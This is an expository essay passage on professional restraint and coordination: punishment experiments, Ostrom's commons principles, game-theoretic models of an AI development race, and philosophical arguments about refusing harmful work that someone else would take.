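Other changes destroyed the norm. Galan and Izquierdo thought that Axelrod's penalties for failing to punish were too large, because people complain to a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom to those who let it pass. When they cut these penalties to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. It also collapsed when they used an equally reasonable model of imitation, picking pairs of agents at random and copying the more successful of each pair. They add that the norm would probably not last in any version where agents could punish non-punishers without also having to punish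 defectors.

Metanorms are therefore an unreliable solution for agents who punish only when they benefit from it. Whether a profession needs metanorms depends on how many of its members would punish a cheat even without benefiting.

### Experiments with punishment

In a 1992 experiment, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues let people pay to punish one another. The participants stayed in the same groups and could build reputations, so they could have punished someone out of self-interest, to make him behave better towards them later. Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to rule out that motive.

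They recruited 112 students in Zurich and used the same group size, endowment of 20 tokens and payoffs as in the experiment on conditional cooperation. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the groups stayed together, while in others a computer reshuffled 24 students into new groups every round, so a student's chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in a random order each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

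In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then buy punishment points against any of them. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9, and ten cost 30.

Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three spends 1 token to punish him, his earnings fall to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything. The group can therefore make free riding unprofitable for 3 tokens, but a selfish member would still keep his token because he will probably never meet the free rider again. If everyone were selfish, nobody would punish or contribute.

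In the reshuffled groups, the students instead contributed an average of 58% of their tokens when punishment was possible, two to four times as much as without it. Without punishment, contributions fell almost to zero over the ten rounds. This is the usual pattern. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round.

Students also punished group members more heavily the further those members fell below the group's standard. This matters because Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline of cooperation to people's wish to contribute a little less than others do. If a small shortfall brings a small punishment, conditional cooperators have a reason to match the others fully, which can stop the slow decline.

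Fehr and Gächter ran a stricter test in 2002, in which no participant met another more than once. Each participant had 20 money units and could give up one to take three from someone else, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Cooperation rose from round to round when participants could punish and fell when they could not. About 84% of the 240 participants punished someone at least once. The economists attributed the punishment to anger at free riders, which would explain why people punish without expecting anything in return.

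These experiments made punishment unusually safe. In the Zurich sessions, participants learned how much they had been punished but not by whom, so they could not take revenge on a particular person. A scientist who accuses a senior colleague may not have the protection of anonymity.

People can also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. The researchers called this antisocial punishment and suggested that some of it was revenge by free riders who had been fined in earlier rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in places where people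 were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

A profession in which many members resent a rule could have the same trouble. If members treat a colleague who follows the rule as a prig, or one who reports violations as a traitor, their power to sanction one another will weaken restraint. Later experiments let people choose whether to join a group that punishes, which may keep some hostile members out.

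### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom also studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for a long time, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource and what the resource includes.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
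3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The users monitor one another, or the monitors answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start small and increase with the seriousness and frequency of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the community's right to organise itself.
8. Large systems consist of smaller organisations nested within bigger ones.

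One of her cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture. The villagers who owned cattle voted on the rules themselves.

Enforcement in Törbel took little extra work because the villagers already had to count the cows each family sent to graze in order to divide the cheese. The official who fined violators kept half of each fine. By paying someone to punish, the village solved the problem that Axelrod's agents could not.

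Graduated sanctions avoid the main fault of the grim trigger. A villager who made an honest mistake received a small penalty and remained in the scheme, and the others went on following the rule. But a light first penalty would do little to deter someone who rarely gets caught, so this principle relies on good monitoring.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They proposed splitting three of the eight into two parts each. For example, they separated the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, because a community can have one without the other. They also reported criticisms that the list leaves out important factors and that policymakers could misuse it as a blueprint.

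The review is good evidence that these features accompany success, but it can't show how much each one contributes. Existing trust among members, for example, may make it easier both to set up monitoring and to keep pastures in good condition. The cases also come from natural resources, where overuse tends to leave visible signs, while a reviewer cannot see how a colleague wrote a review.

Boundaries are harder for professions to enforce. Törbel could keep an outsider's cows off its land, but a conference that excludes a rule-breaker from its proceedings cannot stop him from using the forbidden method elsewhere. Ostrom's principles are therefore more useful against hidden violators, who want to remain members, than against people who openly reject the rules.

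### LaCroix and Mohseni on ethical norms in AI research

AI researchers have written many rules for themselves, usually without the monitoring and sanctions that Ostrom found. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) cites a survey that counted 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, and a 2018 study that found ethical codes had virtually no effect on the behaviour of technology professionals. The paper also models the conditions under which such norms could spread without enforcement.

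In one model, 100 researchers form random groups of N members, which could represent laboratories or university departments. A researcher who follows the norm gives up a fraction c of his resources. If the share of followers in a group falls below a threshold, then with probability r every member of that group loses a fraction m of what he has. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better.

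A researcher who follows the norm changes the group's outcome only if doing so brings the group exactly up to the threshold. If P is the chance of this, the researcher gains on average by following the norm when r × m × P is greater than c. P shrinks as groups get larger. The table applies these payoffs to a case where half of all researchers follow the norm, a group needs half its members to follow it, and r × m = 0.5.

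| Group size | Chance that one researcher decides the outcome | Highest cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 |

If the cost of following the norm is 0.1, following it is worthwhile in a group of ten but not in a group of 20, whatever share of the larger group follows it. In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, lower costs, smaller groups and greater perceived danger always favoured cooperation, and lower thresholds generally did too.

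They recommend that organisations write agreements for individual laboratories or professional bodies before attempting a universal code, and let people choose whether to join. They also advise against putting many demands in one document, because someone who accepts most of them may reject the whole document over one.

The model behind the case for small groups assumes that only a group's members suffer when it fails to reach the threshold, which may not hold for AI. If a laboratory's carelessness mainly harms people outside it, its members have little selfish reason to be careful, and making the laboratory smaller won't change that.

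LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them, since cooperation depends on the danger people perceive. But a profession that discovered the exaggeration might ignore the next warning. Their model leaves out punishment and assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so, which excludes hidden violators.

### Voluntary safety commitments in an AI race

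*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of AI developers who race in pairs for a large prize. It includes both developers who secretly violate a safety commitment and developers who openly reject it. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability p, the risk of disaster. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more.

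The race takes one of three forms, depending on the speed advantage and the risk:

| Risk of disaster p | Range when s = 1.5 | What pays developers best as a group | What developers do without sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

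Restraint needs support only in the middle range. With a risk of 60% and the paper's other standard values, the average payoffs per round come to roughly these amounts:

| Risk of 60% | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| **Unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 31, 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk rises to 70%, an unsafe developer's payoff falls to about 46 against a safe rival and 23 against an unsafe one. The race then becomes an assurance game, but cooperation is fragile because a developer should be safe only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will be.

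Han and colleagues compare two ways of enforcing safety. The first punishes all unsafe development by slowing down the developer responsible. The second lets two developers make a binding commitment to safety before they race, and punishes only those who commit and then break their word. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that openly refuses can take risks without punishment, but a developer willing to commit will also race unsafely against such a rival.

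This last feature protects developers who show restraint from exploitation. At a risk of 60%, two developers who keep a commitment get 51 each. A developer that openly rejects the commitment gets 31, because its rival then acts just as recklessly. A developer that commits and secretly cheats would get more than either, so the arrangement needs sanctions against hidden violators, which either the betrayed partner or an outside institution can impose.

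Commitments made the most difference when the risk was in the lower part of the middle range. At a risk of 60%, they reduced unsafe development for most combinations of the losses that punishment imposed on the punisher and the offender. At 75% and 90%, most developers acted safely with or without commitments. Below 33%, commitments left developers free to take risks, whereas punishing everyone who was unsafe could suppress risks that were worth taking.

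Commitments worked best when sanctions slowed the offender much more than the punisher, with the punisher giving up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce the offender's by 1. When punishment slowed both equally, some developers committed and then cheated. Institutional punishment gave similar results, but it was less effective in the middle range when the institution reduced an offender's speed by only 0.5.

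Han and colleagues treat risk-taking as desirable when the risk of disaster is below 33% because they count only the developers' payoffs. In their model, a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that caused it and harms nobody else. If it also harmed the public, safe development would be better for society even when the risk was much lower, and a scheme that lets developers opt out of safety would be harder to defend.

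The model also makes punishment easy by assuming that punishers reliably detect a partner's broken commitment and have some means of slowing the offender down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation, and note that a worldwide race would probably need an international institution. They modelled commitments only between pairs of developers. In earlier work on larger races without commitments, the range of conditions in which developers voluntarily act safely disappeared as the number of competitors grew.

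## The argument that holding back can be in each party's own interest

Fines and shunning penalize defection. Sometimes no penalty is needed, because defecting harms the defector. In the profession of 100, a member would hold back without one if he bore more than 3 of the 10 points of harm his defection causes, instead of 0.1.

Shared harm can also produce an assurance game. If a single defector can harm everyone, each member has a reason to hold back as long as the others do, but may lose that reason once someone else defects. On this view, many situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas are assurance games.

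Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an extreme example of restraint from self-interest. The whole world coordinates on eating almost no sand, without a treaty, because people know it is bad for them. She argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers would be just as useless to them. No economic force would push them to build it, though they might do so by mistake.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have developed slowly or not at all, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines for about three decades, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year. These cases are good evidence that a large payoff doesn't make a technology inevitable, but weaker evidence that parties hold back out of self-interest, since much of the restraint came from laws and ethics rules.

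### Is the AI race a race?

The main dispute about this argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes two writers who think that rivals cannot hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty was "fanciful", because a side that fell months behind might never catch up, and each side would fear that the other was about to break out of the treaty. Hunter Ash wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a side that keeps its word could not counter a rival that secretly builds a safe superintelligence.

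Grace replied to this kind of argument in Time magazine in 2023. She wrote that a country in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Whether rushing is in a party's own interest therefore depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because Bob might sprint too, and he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob.

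In a later post, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates how people behave from what their incentives are. Cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates, but this doesn't show that a city gains by getting its horse in first, because that depends on what is in the horse.

### A two-player example

Suppose two sides can each race or pause. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a shared pause is worth 6 to each. If anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both sides with −20. A side that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. One side's average payoffs are then:

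| | Other side pauses | Other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pause** | 6 | −20p |
| **Race** | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

If the other side pauses, pausing is better when 6 > 10 − 30p, or when p is above 4/30 (about 13%). If the other side races, racing is better when 5 − 25p > −20p, or whenever p is below 1.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 13% and an assurance game when p is higher. At any level of risk, both sides would prefer a shared pause. But even at a 50% risk, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

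| Risk p | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 | No level is enough |
| 15% | 6 | 5.5 | 1.25 | −3 | 89% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 67% |
| 50% | 6 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 | 19% |

The last column shows the minimum probability that the rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice. At a 20% risk, a side should pause if it is 70% sure that its rival will, but race if it is only 60% sure. Two sides that would both rather avoid a race can therefore keep racing because each fears that the other won't pause.

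The 13% threshold is 4/(4 + 26), because winning is 4 better than a shared pause and disaster is 26 worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same kind of threshold, counting a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as zero. If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

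This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because a side that races against a pausing rival never loses. But the worse losing is, the more certain a side must be that its rival will pause before it makes sense to pause too. If losing were worth −10 instead of 0, a side facing a 20% risk would have to be 80% sure its rival would pause, instead of 67%.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in which each side thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It would rather be first than second, but it may well prefer that neither rush. Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling in such a game. A government that keeps announcing that its rival will obviously race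 gives the rival a reason to race.

### RAND's model

RAND, an American research organisation, published a model whose title seems to settle the question the other way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that:

- two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk;
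- exactly one country develops AGI and gets A, while the other gets B;
- a country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival, and countries at the same pace have equal chances;
- if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the danger of catastrophe;
- both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way.

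Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating is worth 2 before the cost.

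| Cost c | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Assurance game |

The title therefore describes only half of the result. RAND's model and Grace's argument are compatible, and any difference between them would be over the size of c relative to the prize. Abraham and colleagues estimate neither c nor the prize, but they conclude that countries will still have an incentive to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

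In a second version, the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait, and AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone is 1 better off when AGI arrives. Suppose also that each country sticks to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, joint restraint is stable as long as accelerating alone would earn a country at least 0.11 less per round until AGI arrives. At a 50% chance, it would have to earn 1 less. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also hard to sustain if rushing out products brings in more money than careful development, which seems likely for companies at least.

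### The selfish moratorium

*The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that countries could want a pause on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. A nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as well. The essay draws a contrast with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists understood their weapon well and soon ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

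According to the essay, a pause serves a state's interest when the state sees the consequences of losing control as severe enough compared with the winner's advantage, the gap in capability between the rivals, and the uncertainty about the technology. The essay doesn't claim that these conditions hold today. In its account, current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk, and problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if they changed their minds.

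The mathematics comes from a preprint by the same group. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. They measure the cost of catastrophe against a safe win, which is worth 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Cost at which a joint pause becomes stable | Cost at which pausing is best even against a racing rival |
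| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a joint pause is stable only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the other to. Above 8.9, neither would race whatever the other did. A smaller prize makes a pause easier. Greater uncertainty does too, because sprinting then improves a state's chances of winning by less.

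When one state is ahead in the race, the other may openly refuse to pause even if both agree about the danger. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy. Under the conditions in the first row, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because that is its best hope of catching up.

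These thresholds depend on an unusual meaning of "pause". In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win, and in the first row it does so 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races. When both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, safely. The results therefore apply more to careful development than to a moratorium, and a state that had to stop entirely would have less reason to accept one. The 15% is also a rough choice. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

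### When the rival is already racing

One reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a rival's unsafe AI would destroy others along with the rival. The reader argued that you lose if the rival's AI is unsafe, and also if it is safe, because then the rival wins, so you might as well race.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, formalizes this argument by modeling a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. Because a catastrophe would hit both players equally, the loss from it cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting.

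In the two-player example, a side facing a racing rival gets 5(1 − p) − 20p by racing and −20p by pausing. The −20p cancels because it appears in both, so racing is better by 5(1 − p). That difference would be the same if disaster were worth −2,000.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players go ahead despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the example, a joint race has a negative expected payoff when p is above 20%. If disaster were worth −100 instead of −20, that threshold would fall to 4.8%, and each side would still race if it expected the other to.

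The cancellation holds only if one side's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Carlsmith points out that restraint can reduce the danger if the two sides' safety efforts could fail independently. Suppose each side that races has a separate chance p of causing the disaster, so that a second racer adds to the risk. If one side races, the other then gains by racing too only when p is below 20%. Above that, each side does best to pause even if the other races, and a joint pause is the only equilibrium.

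It also requires that the rival keep racing whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop this assumption. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, and racing and restraint are both equilibria when it is moderate. When the risk is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival wanting to avoid disaster too.

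The argument holds only if the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop more capable systems internally before releasing them. A longer delay before release lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Tan's result and theirs come from different assumptions about whether a rival will respond. His seems to fit the last weeks of a secret project better, while theirs seems to better fit years of visible competition between companies.

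Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first. Winning may also bring dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China might start a preventive war before the United States won the race, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

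Reducing the prize can encourage restraint more than increasing the danger does. If winning were worth 7 instead of 10 in the example, pausing would be the best reply to a pausing rival at any risk above 3.7%. If winning were worth less than 6, that would hold even with no risk. However, a side that expected its rival to race would still race. Tan proposes making the winner share the prize and holding whoever deploys an unsafe system liable. If the loser in the example received half the prize, neither side would gain by racing against a racing rival, but someone would have to enforce the sharing.

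### When one side thinks the danger is imaginary

The calculations so far use one value of p for both sides, but real parties disagree about it. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. Experts could easily fall on opposite sides of a 13% threshold.

Someone who puts p at zero expects 10 from racing alone, 6 from a shared pause and 5 from a joint race. He is in a prisoner's dilemma, so all he learns from proof that his rival has stopped is that he can win easily. He might still sign an enforceable agreement, because he would do better in a shared pause than in a joint race.

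But someone who sees no danger probably won't value a pause at 6, because to him it only delays the benefits. If he values it at 4, he prefers a joint race to a joint pause and has no reason to sign an agreement. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that form a Deadlock in each round. Two players who are always unsafe would earn 68 each over the whole race if there were no risk, while two who are always safe would earn 59 each. Safety is better for the pair only if the risk of losing everything is above 13%, so a player who ignored the risk would prefer a joint race.

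One such person can be enough to start a race, as in the earlier mixed game, where only one player had prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If A thinks that p is zero, B expects A to race and so races too, even if B believes there is a 50% chance of disaster. Assuring A of B's good intentions doesn't prevent this, because A isn't racing out of fear of B.

Many people who openly reject a rule may be in A's position. They can be willing to cooperate in general but think that this particular rule protects nobody. Arbel and Tokson quote the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't fully match people's. Someone who holds that view would see a promise of restraint from China as a better chance to win. Other people accept that the danger is real but care more about what they could gain. Grace notes that researchers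 and investors seeking fame and fortune may care far more than the public does about which company wins.

The natural reply is that beliefs about danger change with evidence. People avoid eating sand without any negotiation because they know it would harm them, and A would take B's side if he came to share B's estimate of the danger. The KU Leuven group argues that officials and the public are already becoming more worried. It cites the more than 30,000 signatures on the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, polls in which 43% of respondents feared that AI could cause human extinction and 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments set up.

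This evidence is weaker than it looks because both polls are from 2023 and can't show a rise since then. The group also cites President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. More recent events fit the group's claim better. Fudenberg and Koh report that several heads of American AI companies supported slowing down in September 2026. But the people whose beliefs matter most may also be the ones who would lose most by changing their minds.

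Timing is also a problem, because the most convincing evidence of the danger could come from the disaster itself. Smaller accidents might persuade people earlier. Tan argues that such "warning shots" won't stop a race, and the example suggests he is partly right. An accident that raised both sides' estimates of the risk from 5% to 20% would turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but they would keep racing until each was at least 67% sure that the other would stop. A pause may therefore require evidence about what the rival will do as well as evidence about the danger.

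### Where the three positions part

Pessimists, believers in self-enforcement and those who expect self-interest to produce restraint can accept all the games described so far. They disagree about which of them a given community is playing, and that depends on five questions of fact:

- Does someone else do the work when a person refuses? If so, the refuser bears the cost of restraint and the harm happens anyway. If not, even a lone refuser can reduce it.
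- How much harm can one defector do? A profession that loses 0.1 per member to each cheat has time to warn and punish him. A single racer in the two-player example can bring on the whole disaster.
- Can others see a violation? Punishment requires it, and so does the assurance that a rival has really stopped.
- Can anything reach people who openly reject the rule? If neither expulsion nor assurance moves them, that leaves evidence, payment and law.
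- Does AI change the answers? It could make defection more profitable and harder to spot, or make checking cheaper.

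## Whether refusing matters if someone else will do the work

A scientist offered a job at a chemical weapons laboratory may think that nobody should do such work, and still accept because someone else would take the job if he refused. Jonathan Glover (1975) noted in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that this excuse could cover almost anything, since somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thought that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find the excuse very hard to answer.

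If the excuse that someone else will do the work is sound, it also undermines professional restraint. In the example of the profession with 100 members, if someone else does the work that a member refused, the members don't gain the 10 points his restraint would have brought them, and he still loses 3.

### How much harm a refusal prevents

Let H be the harm a person would do by taking the work, r the chance that someone replaces him if he refuses, and H′ the harm the replacement would do. If he refuses, the expected harm is rH′, so refusing reduces expected harm by H − rH′. The table shows this reduction when H is 100.

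| Chance of replacement r | More careful replacement (H′ = 80) | Equally careful (H′ = 100) | Less careful (H′ = 120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 10 | −8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

A negative number means refusing makes things worse. At r = 0.9, this happens once H′ is above 111. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist, dislikes chemical and biological weapons, but if he turns down a job developing them, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Hardin's selection argument suggests that such cases could be common, because the people who stay in a field after others refuse tend to be less scrupulous.

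The chance of replacement varies widely between jobs. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who meets their standard. Someone who turns down such a firm leaves it one employee smaller, so the chance of replacement is close to zero. But if a supplier turns down a government contract, the government will usually look for another.

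The number of others who could do the work also matters. If there are k of them, and each would independently accept with probability a, then the probability that at least one accepts is r = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

| Others able to do the work | r if each is 10% likely to accept | r if each is 50% likely to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

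A refusal therefore matters more among a handful of AI companies than among thousands of chemists. People's moral judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. *If not me, then who?*, a psychology paper from 2024, proposes a model in which people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace.

### Replies to the excuse

Suppose six companies are each able and willing to do some harmful work. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent nothing, but only because the other five would still do the work. If all six refused, none of the harm would happen, and if five had already refused, the sixth could prevent all of it by refusing too.

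A company that cares about the harm can then be in an assurance game. Suppose H and H′ are both 100, and the company loses 20 by refusing and gives harm to others the same weight as its own losses. It should then refuse whenever r is below 0.8.

Derek Parfit used this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On his view, all six companies act wrongly. *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) goes further in one respect, arguing that a lawyer who defends a client who should be punished acts wrongly even if an equally able lawyer would otherwise take the case.

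Glover rejected a more familiar reply, "what if everyone did that?" He drew on David Lyons, who had argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. If every biologist accepted weapons work, the result would be terrible. But the scientist would be accepting a job that an equally qualified person will take if he doesn't. By Lyons's reasoning, if everyone in exactly that position accepted, the outcome would be no worse than if they had each refused.

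Glover was less tolerant of the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a member of a profession whose cheating leaves each colleague 0.1 worse off. It doesn't apply to the weapons scientist, because his refusal would not reduce the total harm if an equally good replacement were certain.

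Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, describes his position as a defence of consequentialism: an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but acts that seem to make none often have further effects. MacAskill (2014) likewise holds that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career. Parfit's reply seems better suited to agreements within a profession, since it explains why members who could all be replaced might still owe one another restraint. But it doesn't settle whether a member's refusal will do any good, which he may also want to know.

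### What the formula leaves out

Refusing delays the work even when someone else is certain to take it over. If the work does 100 units of harm a year and a replacement needs seven months to get started, the delay prevents about 58 units. The replacement may also be more expensive or less capable, so that the buyer uses less of the work.

A refusal can affect what other people do, and Glover rested much of his argument on this. A scientist who turns down weapons work on principle may make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant will probably just complain about the shortage of jobs. The refuser can also campaign against the work without being a hypocrite. Glover called the effect a spiral when each person's choice changes how many others make the same choice, as in the cascade of conditional cooperators.

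Suppose two other companies are each 50% likely to accept some work that would cause 100 units of harm. A refusal then prevents 25 units. If the refusal also lowers each company's chance of accepting to 40%, then r, the chance that at least one of them accepts, falls from 75% to 64%, and the refusal prevents 36 units. With five other companies, the same change raises the amount prevented only from 3 units to 8.

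The effect of refusing also depends on what other work the refuser and the replacement would do. Glover suggested that the refuser might find useful research to do, while the person who wanted the weapons job probably would not have. But the replacement may leave a useful job to take the weapons job.

These considerations don't always favour refusing. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He also considered a scientist who takes the job to do it as slowly as he can without getting fired. Working slowly would make H smaller than H′. But Glover warned that a person who has to deceive his colleagues all day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

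Finally, some people refuse because they do not want to be the one who does the harm. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in the novelist's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. Williams used an example to defend a related idea of integrity. A traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and if he shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should shoot. Glover objected that a traveller who refuses puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's lives, and that we can admire someone's character and still think he decided wrongly.

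This objection is powerful when refusing leads to nineteen extra deaths. It has no force when the replacement would do exactly as much harm, because then refusing leaves nobody else worse off. In that case even a weak concern for integrity is a good enough reason for someone to refuse, if he can afford to.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied image-recognition software. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

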